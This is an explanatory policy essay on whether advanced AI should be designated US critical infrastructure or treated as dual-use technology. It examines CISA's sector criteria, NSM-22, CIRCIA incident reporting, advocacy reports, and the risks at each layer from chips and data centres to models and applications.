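# Should AI be classed as critical infrastructure and as dual-use technology?

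## What the two labels mean and who applies them

Governments use the categories of critical infrastructure and dual-use technology to decide which parts of an economy need special treatment. Critical infrastructure covers the systems a country cannot do without, such as the power grid, water supply and banks. Dual-use technology has both civilian and military uses, or can both help people and seriously harm them. Policy groups and some former officials want advanced AI placed in one category or the other. The choice matters because the first label is mainly a reason to protect something and the second a reason to restrict it.

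No US president appears to have designated AI a critical infrastructure sector as of early December 2026. A designation is the official act that places a sector, company or facility in the category. CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* counted 16 sectors in August, none of them AI, and later federal announcements are consistent with that count. In October the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which coordinates the protection of critical infrastructure, published a strategy that lists "superintelligence" beside quantum computing as a new technology to secure (Help Net Security, *CISA lays out plan to push cyber adversaries out*, 2026). On 2 December CISA and two other federal bodies issued a joint statement on cryptography that grouped AI developers, cloud providers and chip makers into one "ecosystem" and mentioned critical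 infrastructure providers separately (The Paypers, *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*).

Two groups have made the fullest requests for AI to be classed as critical infrastructure. In *The Invisible Backbone* (2026), the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation asks the president to designate the whole AI sector, from chip design to the platforms that deliver models to customers, and to put CISA in charge of it. In *Securing the Stack* (2026), American Security Project asks for only AI data centres to become the 17th critical infrastructure sector. Under that plan, a developer (an organisation that trains an AI model and supplies it) could fall outside the sector if it rented all its computing power.

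Two former homeland security officials told CyberScoop that they expect AI to be classed as critical infrastructure in some form. Matt Hayden, a former assistant secretary, thinks the label will cover at least frontier models, the most capable general models of their time, perhaps as part of an existing sector. He also expects departments to fight over which one leads, and noted that the space and cloud industries have asked for the same status.

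### Critical infrastructure

Congress wrote the US definition of critical infrastructure into law in 2001, weeks after the September 11 attacks (42 U.S.C. 5195c), so a president can interpret it but cannot change it. It covers "systems and assets, whether physical or virtual," that are "so vital to the United States" that their "incapacity or destruction" would have a "debilitating impact" on security, the national economy, national public health or safety, or any combination of these.

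Under the definition, whether something is critical infrastructure depends entirely on the consequences of losing it. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026) traces this approach to American and British air-war theorists between the world wars, who looked for the industries whose destruction would cripple an enemy. In the late 1990s US officials applied the same analysis to their own country. They have had some of the same trouble identifying the nodes that truly matter as bombing planners had in the Second World War.

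A sector is a group of assets, systems or networks that provide a common function to the economy, government or society. Meeting this definition is one of four criteria CISA has proposed for recognising a new sector. The 16 US sectors are chemicals; commercial facilities; communications; critical manufacturing; dams; the defense industrial base; emergency services; energy; financial services; food and agriculture; government services and facilities; healthcare and public health; information technology; nuclear reactors, materials and waste; transportation; and water and wastewater. Barack Obama set out this list in a 2013 directive, and Joe Biden kept it in National Security Memorandum 22 in 2024. Each sector has a federal agency, called its sector risk management agency, that leads the government's work with it.

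The sector list doesn't specify which companies count as critical. Bob Kolasky, who ran CISA's National Risk Management Center from 2018 to 2022 and kept some of the government's lists of critical entities, points out in *Examining Critical Infrastructure Definitions and Priorities* that there is no single list. The Department of Homeland Security's first attempt at a national database grew from 160 assets in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, and included petting zoos. A later priority list held 1,404 assets in 2021, and officials put 88 of them in the top tier. A separate, unpublished list names the companies, numbering in the low hundreds, where a cyber incident could be catastrophic for a region or the country.

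So AI companies can count as critical infrastructure even though there is no AI sector. Amazon, Microsoft and Google belonged to the information technology sector's coordinating council when Kolasky wrote, though Nvidia, the main designer of AI chips, did not. He treats a Microsoft data centre in a large city as an obvious case of critical infrastructure. According to Hayden, a federal programme called ANCHOR-CI, which began in July 2026, lets CISA's director add individual companies to existing sectors. A frontier developer could therefore receive the label without a presidential announcement about AI.

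### The two senses of dual-use

In export law, dual-use means usable for both civilian and military purposes. For example, a machine tool that cuts turbine blades for airliners can also cut parts for missiles. The Commerce Department keeps the main US list of such items, and a company may need a licence to send a listed item abroad. This requirement, called an export control, can cover software and technical knowledge as well as goods.

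In research policy, "dual-use" describes work that could bring both benefit and serious harm, whether or not it interests the military. An experiment that shows how a virus could spread more easily may help vaccine makers prepare, but it may also help someone who wants to start an outbreak. Here the people who apply the label are mostly research funders and university review committees, who try to do so before the experiment takes place or the paper is published.

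Arguments about AI often switch between the two senses of "dual-use". A model that could guide an untrained person towards a biological weapon is dual-use in the research sense, even if no military uses it. The ability to find software vulnerabilities fits both senses. Anthropic claims that its Claude Mythos Preview model has found thousands of serious ones, and Americans for Responsible Innovation cites this claim as evidence of the model's value to national security. A hospital can use such a discovery to repair its systems, a criminal can use it to break in, and a military cyber unit can save it for a war.

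### Loss and misuse at five layers

Officials deciding whether something is critical infrastructure consider what would happen if it were lost. For the dual-use label, they consider what would happen if the wrong person had it or used it. The same thing can be a serious concern on one test and a minor one on the other. A city suffers badly when its sewage works stops, but a thief gains little from the plans. A recipe for a nerve agent is dangerous if the wrong person has it, though hardly anyone would be worse off if every copy disappeared.

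AI raises both concerns, but in different parts of the technology, which the table separates into five layers. Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

| Layer | If it is lost | If the wrong person has it or uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Developers cannot expand or replace their computing capacity; existing systems run on for a time | A rival state can train and run advanced models of its own |
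| Data centres | The services they host stop until operators move them elsewhere | A buyer whom export controls should exclude rents the computing power instead |
| Model weights | The developer restores a backup or, if no copy survives, trains the model again | A thief runs the model without the developer's safeguards or oversight |
| Models served to customers | Every business built on the model stops or changes supplier | A customer uses the model for hacking, fraud or weapons work |
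| Applications | One hospital, bank or office goes back to another tool or to manual work | An intruder or a user turns the tool against the people it serves |

On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones struck three Amazon Web Services facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, which American Security Project describes as the first publicly confirmed military attack on AI-capable data centres. The group also counts more than 440 "high-impact" uses of AI in the US public sector, meaning uses in which a system's output is the main basis for a decision with significant effects on citizens or national security. If the computing behind those systems fails, the agencies need a backup site or another way to make those decisions.

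The wrong party can also gain access at the same layer. Americans for Responsible Innovation recounts that Shenzhen University, which has links to the Chinese state, used Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips through Amazon's cloud, without the chips having to cross a border. At the chip layer, the danger of loss comes largely from concentration. Much of the world's chip manufacturing sits in a few clusters in East Asia, and China has restricted exports of gallium and germanium, two metals that chip makers need.

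The two concerns differ most for model weights. If a thief copies them, the developer still has the original and its service continues uninterrupted. However grave its consequences, the theft itself hardly fits the 2001 definition of critical infrastructure, which concerns incapacity or destruction. But it is a central case for anyone worried about dual-use technology. The difference is greatest for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Once thousands of people hold copies, total loss of the model is nearly impossible, and nobody can recall it from a person who misuses it.

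Models offered as a service carry two risks. A handful of companies build the foundation models that other firms' products run on, so one failure can affect many customers at once. Their business also requires these companies to answer queries from people they don't know. Some customers use this access for distillation, which means sending a model huge numbers of queries and training a cheaper imitation on the answers. In April 2026 the White House science office accused foreign actors of doing this to US models on an industrial scale.

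Sabotage does not fit neatly under either label. In July 2025 an attacker inserted malicious instructions into Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant with 964,000 installations, and only a syntax error kept them from running. The tool still worked, and its owners still had it. Americans for Responsible Innovation worries about poisoned training data for a similar reason, since users may not notice that a model that seems to work has been turned against them. A court or an agency would have to decide whether "incapacity" covers a system that runs but that nobody should trust.

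### What gives a label legal force

Each label has legal effect only where a statute or an order attaches duties, powers or benefits to it. Kolasky stresses that the government's authority to impose requirements on critical infrastructure companies is limited and mostly does not depend on the designation. Power companies, for example, must follow reliability standards because Congress provided for them in energy law. Designation mainly brings attention and help, including threat intelligence and free security services.

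Dual-use works similarly. Lorries, cameras and spreadsheets all have military uses, and a firm can usually sell them abroad without a licence. It needs one when an official has put items with certain specifications on a control list, or when a rule covers a particular buyer or end use.

The United States already has an official label for some AI models, but it requires little of developers. An order that Donald Trump signed on 2 June 2026 creates the category of "covered frontier model" for systems whose hacking abilities pass a classified threshold, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which systems qualify. Magnolia Tribune's *Trump signs an executive order to vet top AI models* (2026) reports that the government may examine these models for up to a month before release. But developers take part voluntarily, and National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* notes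 that the order expressly rules out reading it as authority for mandatory licensing.

A government also needs doctrine to guide what it does with the things it has labelled. Military doctrine is the set of principles that guide the actions of armed forces; it has authority, but commanders use judgement in applying it. In civilian government, doctrine means principles, settled before a particular case arises, about what to protect, whom to restrict, who acts and how. CISA's October strategy contains civilian doctrine. MeriTalk reports in *CISA Strategy Prioritizes Proactive Cyber Defense, Highest-Risk Infrastructure* that the agency will give less priority to preparing for every hazard alike and will concentrate on systems whose disruption would do the most damage.

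Two agencies could both class AI as critical infrastructure and still follow different doctrines. The Congressional Research Service distinguishes asset protection, which means finding the most important facilities and hardening them, from resilience, which means arranging the whole system so that it depends less on any single facility. Federal policy mixes the two. Applied to AI, asset protection would mean guards and stricter security at a few large data centres. Under resilience, hospitals and banks would keep a second supplier or a way to work without the model.

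### AI as infrastructure and AI inside infrastructure

The phrase "AI and critical infrastructure" covers two subjects. The first is AI as infrastructure, where the chips, data centres and models would themselves be labelled critical. The second is AI inside infrastructure, such as software that a water utility uses to predict pump failures. The utility is already in a critical sector because it supplies water. It is also a deployer, meaning an organisation that uses an AI system in its own operations, and its duties as a utility do not automatically pass to the company that made the software.

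Most of the government's work so far concerns AI used within infrastructure. CSET's *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI*, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, examined the benefits and risks for operators who adopt AI systems. In April 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards body, began a guide to managing them; ANSI's *NIST to Develop Profile for Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure* (2026) lists energy, water and transport among the sectors it will address. These efforts rely on sector plans that are often out of date. When Senator Warner's office (2026) announced a bill to make CISA update them, it said that some sectors' cybersecurity plans had not been revised in more than a decade.

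Advocates of designation cite the use of AI within critical infrastructure as evidence that AI is itself critical infrastructure. American Security Project says 60 percent of critical infrastructure operators have adopted AI, and Americans for Responsible Innovation cites a 2024 survey in which 64 percent of federal employees said they used it daily or several times a week. These figures show that AI is common but not that its loss would be debilitating, because an employee may use a tool every day and still manage without it. Showing that would require knowing which functions fail when the model does, how soon, and whether a substitute is ready. Kolasky, who expects developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic to receive the critical infrastructure label eventually, told CyberScoop that working out how each sector uses and depends on AI will remain an important task.

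## Whether AI meets the test for critical infrastructure

AI as a whole does not yet clearly meet the government's test for a new critical infrastructure sector. Large data centres come closest, because a failure at one cloud provider has already disrupted banks, airlines and phone companies. There is plenty of evidence that people use AI models, but little about what would happen if the models stopped working.

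The test comes from a report that CISA prepared and the Department of Homeland Security (2021) sent to the president. An appendix lists five questions about a proposed sector. Is the sector a logical collection of assets, systems or networks? Does it provide a common function to the economy, government or society? Could its disruption have debilitating effects on security, the economy, public health or safety? Does it face risks that existing arrangements do not fully address? Do its main participants need a partnership beyond those they already have? Americans for Responsible Innovation merges the first two questions and uses four criteria: a coherent sector, debilitating effects if disrupted, a gap in governance, and a benefit from coordination.

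The department recommends designation when every answer is yes, but it also calls the process a deliberation and "not a fixed algorithm". Its test for harm is looser than the 2001 statute, which defines critical systems as those whose loss "would" have a debilitating impact. In its appendix, the department asks only whether disruption "could" have one. Disruption of almost any large industry could be debilitating in a bad enough case. "Would" is the better standard because a president cannot change the statute.

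In their August 2026 report for Americans for Responsible Innovation, Terrence Kelly and Jessica Maksimov make one argument for each of the four criteria. They say that government, the military, banks, power companies and software firms have all built AI into their work, and that much of that AI runs on a handful of foundation models, so one attack or flaw could spread widely. They add that no agency has authority to match that risk, and that a company can defend only its own systems.

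### Whether AI forms one sector

Kelly and Maksimov define the AI sector as the organisations, facilities and technologies that exist mainly to develop, train, deploy and run AI systems. They divide it into four parts: model development, including weights and specialised software; computing facilities; chip design and manufacturing; and the platforms that deliver models to customers. They treat power and communications as separate sectors, except for equipment built specifically for AI, such as generators on a data centre campus.

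The phrase "primary purpose" is hard to apply to data centres. A cloud company may run AI models in the same buildings as payroll systems and shopping sites, and the mix changes with demand. Under this definition, an operator could enter or leave the sector by changing what its servers run.

It is also unclear what common function AI provides. A chatbot, a fraud detector and a program that forecasts electricity demand share a technique more than a purpose. But the existing sectors are not much better defined. Information technology is one of them, even though it also supplies tools for every kind of work.

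A more serious problem is that the evidence covers two different kinds of AI. Kelly and Maksimov cite federal reports showing that banks have relied on AI to detect fraud for over a decade and that the power industry has long used machine learning to analyse grid data. Neither use requires a foundation model from a frontier developer. The argument that a handful of companies control AI therefore applies to newer products, not to the AI these industries have depended on longest. To show that losing OpenAI or Anthropic would harm the banking system, one would need to know what banks now run on those companies' models.

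AI can meet this criterion if officials read it generously. A sector limited to frontier developers and the platforms that serve their models would meet it more easily, because its members supply a common service.

### Whether losing AI would be debilitating

Most of Kelly and Maksimov's adoption figures date from 2023 to 2025. In a 2025 survey, 51 percent of professional programmers used AI tools every day. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in April 2025 that AI wrote about 30 percent of the company's code. GitHub claimed in February 2023 that its Copilot assistant wrote 46 percent of code. Kelly and Maksimov warn that both companies have a commercial reason to report high numbers. Use has probably grown since then, but Kelly and Maksimov also cite a 2025 MIT study that found a wide gap between interest and reliance. Of the organisations surveyed, 60 percent had evaluated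 generative AI tools built for companies, and 5 percent had put one into production.

The report's most recent evidence is military. In 2026 the Pentagon's deputy secretary, Steve Feinberg, made Palantir's Maven Smart System a program of record, which gives it an established place in military budgets. He intends the armed forces to integrate the AI system into command and control. Losing such a system in wartime could matter far more than losing an AI office assistant, though the integration is still under way.

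Outages show harm more directly than surveys do. In October 2025 a fault in one Amazon Web Services region affected the domain name system, which translates web addresses into the numbers computers use. Foundation for Defense of Democracies' *Data Centers, Telecommunications Networks, and Space-Based Systems* (2026), testimony to a House subcommittee, lists global banks, Venmo, Coinbase, AT&T, Delta Airlines and Zoom among those affected. The outage lasted less than a day, and a security consultancy cited in the testimony estimated that it may have cost the world economy billions of dollars. The cause was a simple misconfiguration, and the witness argued that sabotage would have caused a longer and more damaging outage. After Iran's March 2026 strikes on Gulf data centres, millions of people in Dubai and Abu Dhabi lost access to transport, food delivery and financial services.

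These were failures of general cloud computing, and neither the testimony nor Kelly and Maksimov's report gives comparable figures for an outage at a model developer. Even the October outage probably falls short of "debilitating", because the US economy can absorb a loss of that size if service returns within a day. But the outage shows that one fault can stop many unrelated services at once, and a week-long outage would matter much more.

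Kelly and Maksimov expect AI failures to spread in a similar way. They cite NIST's warning about "algorithmic monoculture", in which many organisations make decisions with the same model and so are more likely to make the same mistakes at the same time. An attacker who corrupted a foundation model could also harm every product built on it.

Their main documented case is the July 2025 attack on Amazon Q Developer. The attacker exploited a flaw to change the official product, which programmers download from a widely used marketplace, and only a syntax error kept the malicious code from running. The figure of 964,000 is the number of installations, not the number of computers the code would have damaged. The attacker tampered with the product and not with the model behind it, much as criminals and spies have corrupted ordinary software updates. The case shows that one compromised AI product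 can reach a great many customers, but not that a flaw can spread from a foundation model into everything built on it.

The main objection to calling the loss of AI debilitating is that AI is easier to replace than water or electricity. A company that sends text to one model can often send it to another, and an office can go back to doing the work by hand.

Switching to another model and having staff take over both have limits. A hospital that has tested and approved only one model cannot safely switch overnight, and a rival provider may not have enough spare computing power if half the market moves to it at once. A second model gives less protection against bad answers than against an outage, because the leading models were trained on much of the same data. Staff can take over only if there are enough of them and they know something is wrong. Kelly and Maksimov cite a review of 74 studies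 in healthcare, aviation and the military, which found that people's oversight weakens when an automated system gives them an answer.

### How substitutes change the result

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on these alternatives. Suppose hospitals across a country use AI to check prescriptions for dangerous combinations, and 40 percent of the checks run on one provider's model. The provider goes offline for 24 hours. For half of the affected checks, the hospital has neither a second provider ready nor enough pharmacists to do the work by hand.

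The lost service is 0.40 × 0.50 × 24 = 4.8 hours, which means the country misses as many checks as if the whole system had stopped for that long. If hospitals can replace all but 5 percent of the affected checks, the loss falls to 0.48 hours, or about 29 minutes. If officials count any loss above two hours as debilitating, the same outage at the same provider meets the test in the first case but not in the second.

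| Invented case | Share using the provider | Share that cannot switch in time | Length of outage | Equivalent loss of the whole function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few substitutes | 40% | 50% | 24 hours | 4.8 hours |
| Good substitutes | 40% | 5% | 24 hours | 0.48 hours |
| Good substitutes, twice the adoption | 80% | 5% | 24 hours | 0.96 hours |
| Good substitutes, week-long outage | 40% | 5% | 168 hours | 3.36 hours |

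Doubling adoption does not change whether AI meets the test, as long as hospitals can switch to a substitute. In the 24-hour outage with 40 percent adoption, the loss exceeds two hours once about 21 percent of the affected checks have no substitute. A drill in which hospitals turned the model off for a day would show whether they are above or below that share, which a survey of how many hospitals use AI would not.

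The formula doesn't account for hospitals finding more substitutes as a week goes on, so the last row probably overstates the loss. If the missing checks all fall on a few hospitals, patients there may suffer badly even though the national average stays low.

### Whether existing arrangements already manage the risk

Much of what Kelly and Maksimov call the AI sector already belongs to other sectors. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies notes that data centres and cloud services fall partly under information technology and partly under communications. Frontier models could be placed there too, as Hayden suggested to CyberScoop. CISA also has AI work under the June 2026 executive order. According to MeriTalk's *CISA Prepares Wave of AI Initiatives Following New Executive Order*, the agency's acting director, Nick Andersen, described three areas: securing advanced models, using AI for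 cyber defence, and helping organisations understand the risks of adopting it.

But being in a sector does not mean anyone is managing the risk. The government last completed its national infrastructure protection plan in 2013, and the newest public plan for the communications sector dates from 2015. A joint government and industry task force on technology supply chains expired in January 2026. At the April hearing, according to ClearanceJobs, Representative Andy Ogles complained that current policy does not make clear which agency should lead if someone attacks a data centre.

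The government's process for identifying the most important companies also has a gap. PubKGroup's *Critical Infrastructure Designation for Major Cloud Service Providers* notes that an Obama order kept "commercial information technology" off a list of the most critical entities. Cloud companies remained part of the information technology sector, but the exclusion could keep some of the largest suppliers off the list, which was meant for priority attention.

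The gap is real, but closing it may not require a new sector. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies wants Congress to create a sector for space, but for data centres it asks only that Congress require CISA to explain where they fit within the existing sectors. It also wants sector plans updated every two years. If CISA did both and still had no one responsible for dealing with poisoned training data or a failure at a major model provider, the case for a separate AI sector would be stronger.

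### Whether coordination would help

Frontier developers have good commercial reasons to protect their secrets and their customers' data, but Kelly and Maksimov point out that these protections don't extend beyond each company. A government partner could warn several developers about the same foreign campaign, or put them in touch with the utilities and banks that use their models. Maksimov told CyberScoop that CISA should lead because it already works across departments and industries.

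The Congressional Research Service found that some existing partnerships drew little interest from industry, while others seem to have helped build active communities. In 2025 the Trump administration abolished the legal framework that let companies and officials talk confidentially. Afterwards, according to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, sector leaders cancelled meetings and refused to share a cyber working group's findings. ANCHOR-CI has since replaced that framework, though Kolasky said it was unclear whether the new programme would work better. He thinks CISA is well placed to lead on AI, but warned against telling a new sector to function like the other 16, because those are "all over the place".

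CISA is also short of staff. According to the foundation's testimony, its vacancy rate was 40 percent in key areas. Federal News Network's *CISA chief details hiring progress, AI BOD* (2026) reported that the agency expected to make about 180 job offers by the end of June, towards an initial goal of 329 essential staff. Andersen called for "ruthless prioritization", which would be harder if the agency also took responsibility for an industry that includes both chatbots and chip factories.

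If critical infrastructure includes everything, the category can't help set priorities. David Bernstein, then a law student, made a similar point about satellites, arguing that one that tracks hurricanes heading for energy and chemical plants may be essential, while a research satellite that monitors the poles may not be. He argued that if CISA made every operator report its cyber incidents, it could be swamped with reports of breaches that don't affect critical infrastructure.

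Kelly and Maksimov offer a partial answer: CISA and NIST would rank AI systems by capability, use and potential harm, and the government would identify the companies whose failure would matter most. That would keep a small chatbot firm from receiving the same attention as a major model provider. But most of the benefit would come from the ranking, which officials could begin without creating a sector. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told ClearanceJobs that if CISA loses capacity while data centres grow more important, policymakers "trade substance for ceremony". AI meets this criterion only if CISA gets the staff and expertise to make the partnership useful.

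### Why space and the bioeconomy stayed off the list in 2024

The 2021 report that set out the criteria recommended applying them to space systems and the bioeconomy (industries based on biological research and production). It recommended evaluating whether to establish a space sector, but some later accounts overstate this. The Cipher Brief's *The Biden Administration Left Space Vulnerable to Cyberattack*, for example, says CISA recommended establishing one.

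The White House showed little enthusiasm for the idea. README's *Space hacking risks pose cyber policy test for Biden admin* reported that Chris Inglis, then national cyber director, answered "I don't think so" when asked whether space would become the 17th sector. Nextgov's *Critical infrastructure blueprint gets long-awaited update but maintains status quo* (2024) reported that Biden's April 2024 memorandum added neither candidate. The memorandum did not add cloud computing either, according to MeriTalk's *White House Enlists Intel Agencies in Critical Infrastructure Protection*. Via Satellite's *It’s Unanimous* (2026) still described space as critical in practice but not officially a sector.

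According to officials quoted by Americans for Responsible Innovation, space was rejected because it was already so ingrained in "many different sectors" that a separate one made no sense, and the bioeconomy because the risks to it were not unique enough. The Cipher Brief instead blames the council of agencies that advises on sectors, which works by consensus and could not agree on anything bold. That fits Hayden's recollection that every agency had to accept the same lead before a document on space could go through. He expects a similar fight over AI, in which the Commerce and Treasury departments now have larger roles.

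Kelly and Maksimov argue that AI differs from space and the bioeconomy because those sectors already had regulators and lead agencies, while AI has no comparable authority. They also say AI faces unique threats: poisoned training data, stolen model weights, distillation and dependence on a few foundation models.

The comparison with space does not help Kelly and Maksimov much. Officials said they rejected a space sector because space runs through many sectors, and that is at least as true of AI. Maksimov's own case for CISA is that AI will be "so prevalent" across finance, energy and government. If the officials were right about space, their reasoning counts against an AI sector too. Kelly and Maksimov would have a better argument if they said the 2024 decision was wrong, as the Foundation for Defense of Democracies does. It argues that space needs someone in charge precisely because it is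 entangled with so many sectors.

Their argument is stronger against the reason given for the bioeconomy, because poisoned training data is an unusual threat that few agencies know how to detect. The other threats they list support their case less. Stealing or imitating a model leaves the original service running, so neither shows that losing the service would be debilitating. Dependence on a few suppliers is not unique to AI. The foundation cites a ranking in which three companies hold 63 percent of the world cloud market, but cloud computing did not get its own sector in 2024.

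### Verdicts for the five layers

A long break in the supply of advanced chips would probably do debilitating economic harm, though slowly, because existing machines would keep running. Chips therefore meet the harm part of the test. A new US critical infrastructure sector would do less for chips than for the other layers, because many of the factories are in East Asia, where CISA has no authority.

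The largest data centres have the strongest claim to be critical infrastructure, because their failure can stop unrelated services within minutes and customers may have no second site ready. Smaller centres that an operator can quickly replace do not qualify merely because they run AI. The large facilities already belong to existing critical infrastructure sectors, so they mainly need a clear lead agency and a current plan.

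Model weights fail the test because stealing them does not interrupt the service, and a developer is unlikely to lose every copy. Corrupted weights could cause serious harm, but the harm would come through the services that run them.

The evidence does not show that AI models served to customers are critical infrastructure. A provider would qualify if its model failed and an essential service could not replace it before serious harm occurred. Hayden and Kolasky expect the government to apply the label, but they do not measure what would happen if a provider failed. Kelly and Maksimov list many services that use AI, but they do not show which would fail without it or how soon. Officials could check this for one provider and one service at a time, though the answer may change quickly as organisations cut the staff who used to do the work that AI now does.

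Most AI applications fail the test because losing one tool affects one organisation, which can usually manage without it for a while. The exceptions are tools inside essential services, such as a large bank's fraud detection or a utility's control software. Those operators already belong to a critical sector, so regulators can deal with the tool as part of the operator.

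## What a United States designation would change for AI developers

If the president designated AI a critical infrastructure sector, developers would immediately face almost no new legal duties. They would gain a lead federal agency, a council they could join, and a better claim to intelligence and free security services. Only Congress, or an agency that already has power over the developer, could impose rules with penalties.

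In the table, "automatic" means a step follows from designation without a further decision, and "discretionary" means an official can choose whether to take it.

| Step | Status | Effect on a developer |
|---|---|---|
| Presidential memorandum creating the sector | Discretionary | None by itself |
| Lead agency | President chooses; the agency's duties then follow automatically | One agency becomes the main federal contact |
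| Industry council | Discretionary; companies choose whether to join | Regular meetings with officials and other firms |
| List of systemically important entities | Discretionary, and possible without a new sector | Priority for federal attention |
| Threat intelligence | Discretionary | Warnings about foreign campaigns |
| Free federal services | Discretionary, on request and if staff are available | Scans, incident response, software |
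| Incident reporting | Requires a final rule that covers the company | Deadlines of 72 and 24 hours |
| Binding security standards for AI | New statute, unless a regulator already has the power | Enforceable duties |

### The president's decision and the lead agency

*National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience* (Biden, 2024), known as NSM-22, sets the procedure for creating a sector. It requires the secretary of homeland security to recommend changes to the list of sectors, subsectors and lead agencies. The president then decides, and neither Congress nor the companies have to agree. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants the president to designate AI in a similar new memorandum.

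NSM-22 still seems to be in force, although Trump has revoked much of what Biden signed. In March 2025 he ordered a review of federal critical infrastructure policy, including NSM-22, but he does not appear to have replaced it. In June 2026 he rewrote the cybersecurity rules for military and intelligence systems. ExecutiveGov's *Trump Releases National Security Systems Cybersecurity Policy* names two older directives that he rescinded, and NSM-22 is not one of them. He could withdraw NSM-22 at any time, which would end any benefit that depends on it alone.

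NSM-22 gives orders to federal agencies. Freshfields explains that they can impose mandatory requirements on companies only under powers they already have. Where those powers fall short, the memorandum has agencies draft requests to Congress. Crowell & Moring, in *Changes to Critical Infrastructure Requirements* (2025), told owners and operators to expect new security and information-sharing obligations. But no agency has general authority over the security of AI models, so binding standards for the whole industry would need a new statute. One proposal, from Americans for Responsible Innovation, is for Congress to direct CISA to set up a task force that would audit data centres and work with companies on enforceable standards.

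Under NSM-22, the lead agency's duties are mostly supportive. It deals with companies day to day, assesses the sector's risks, passes on intelligence and assists after an incident. It must also make an official of at least assistant secretary rank accountable for the work. The Department of Homeland Security already leads eight sectors, largely through CISA.

Agencies that disagree about who should lead take the dispute to the Federal Senior Leadership Council. If they cannot agree there, the matter goes to the National Security Council under NSM-22, so the White House can impose a decision. The White House could also avoid much of the dispute by making AI a subsector of information technology, which CISA already leads.

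### Councils, ANCHOR-CI and the priority list

A sector usually has two councils, one made up of officials and chaired by the lead agency, and one that companies organise themselves. For almost two decades, the two could meet in private under the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council. The Advisory Council was exempt from the federal law that normally requires advisory committees to hold open meetings and publish their records, so a bank could describe a weakness in its systems without revealing it to attackers. The Department of Homeland Security abolished the Advisory Council in March 2025.

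The department introduced ANCHOR-CI to replace it in July 2026. Hayden, the former homeland security official who spoke to CyberScoop, said CISA can use ANCHOR-CI to bring companies together quickly when a new threat appears, without waiting for a standing council to meet. That would suit AI because a newly released model can expose flaws in software that banks, hospitals and utilities all use.

The programme also reportedly lets CISA's director add individual companies to existing sectors. Hayden did not explain whether a company could refuse or what it would have to do once added. Since even a presidential memorandum cannot give CISA new regulatory powers, the company would probably gain access to meetings and help, with few obligations.

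Private meetings are of limited use if companies fear being sued for what they share. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects some monitoring and sharing that might otherwise break wiretapping or surveillance rules. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reported in November 2026 that the law would expire in December. The law applies whether or not a company is in a designated sector, so renewing it would probably do more for information sharing than creating an AI sector.

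The government also keeps a list of systemically important entities, the organisations whose failure would do the widest damage. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy explains that under NSM-22, CISA's director, as national coordinator, identifies them with advice from the lead agencies. Officials use the unpublished list to decide where to focus. CISA could already consider some AI companies for the list, because large cloud providers belong to the information technology sector. Being listed brings government attention, but NSM-22 cannot by itself impose licensing requirements or fines on listed entities.

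### Intelligence and free services

The free services CyberScoop lists include incident response, help keeping operations running, security software and tailored threat intelligence. They would help a small data centre operator more than a frontier developer, which can afford to hire its own security firm. But a frontier developer cannot buy classified information about who is trying to steal from it. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants the intelligence agencies to prepare estimates of the risks to AI and share them with the industry where the law allows. The president could order that work without designating a sector.

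Agencies also have to divide these services among a very large group. Federal News Network's *Three key steps for Homeland Security's new AI Board* (2024), a commentary, pointed out that the 16 sectors cover well over half of the US economy, including casinos and cosmetics. Belonging to a sector therefore gives a company little priority, and being on the confidential list matters more.

Some of the coordination that advocates want has begun without designation. In July 2026 the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse where AI developers, security firms, banks and utilities share the software flaws that advanced models find. *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026) reported that engineers from government and industry would check the flaws, decide which were most urgent and fix them. A year earlier, Trump's AI Action Plan had called for an AI information-sharing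 centre led by the Department of Homeland Security, though SC Media's *AI-powered cyber defenses for critical infrastructure advanced by Trump ‘action plan’* noted that the plan proposed no extra spending.

Gold Eagle has not solved the problem. In November, software failures disrupted airlines and banks, reportedly because companies had rushed out patches for flaws that AI had found. With better coordination, companies might have released those patches over a longer period or tested them first. But Gold Eagle was already responsible for prioritizing repairs, and designation would not by itself have given it more engineers.

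### Incident reporting under CIRCIA

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, or CIRCIA, could create the most concrete new duty for developers. A covered company must report a serious cyber incident to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it. If a company fails to report, CISA can demand information, issue a subpoena and refer the case to the Justice Department.

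The deadlines bind companies only once CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA proposed the rule in April 2024, missed the legal deadline of October 2025, and moved its target to May 2026. The final rule appears not to have been in force by early December 2026. CNA reported that members of Trump's AI task force were still discussing how to encourage critical sectors to report AI-powered attacks at their November meeting, which is consistent with no rule being in force.

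Americans for Responsible Innovation expects designation to bring AI under CIRCIA, but the law is less clear. It covers companies in a critical infrastructure sector as defined in the 2013 Obama directive, and JD Supra describes that directive's 16 sectors, which do not include AI, as the focus of the act. CISA's *National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience* confirms that NSM-22 has since replaced the directive. CISA could therefore argue that the law now follows the current list, while a company that did not want to report could argue that it still follows the 2013 list.

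Many developers would be covered even if AI were not made a critical infrastructure sector of its own. CISA's 2024 proposed rule would apply to any company in an existing sector that exceeds the federal size standards for a small business. It would also apply to firms of any size that knowingly supply information technology to the federal government. CISA estimated that the rule would cover more than 300,000 organisations. A large developer that sells its models to federal agencies would probably be among them.

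CIRCIA would also cover some harms that fall outside the definition of critical infrastructure. The proposed rule counts a substantial loss of confidentiality as a reportable incident, which would probably include the theft of model weights. Tampering with training data by an intruder could also be reportable, because the rule covers a loss of integrity.

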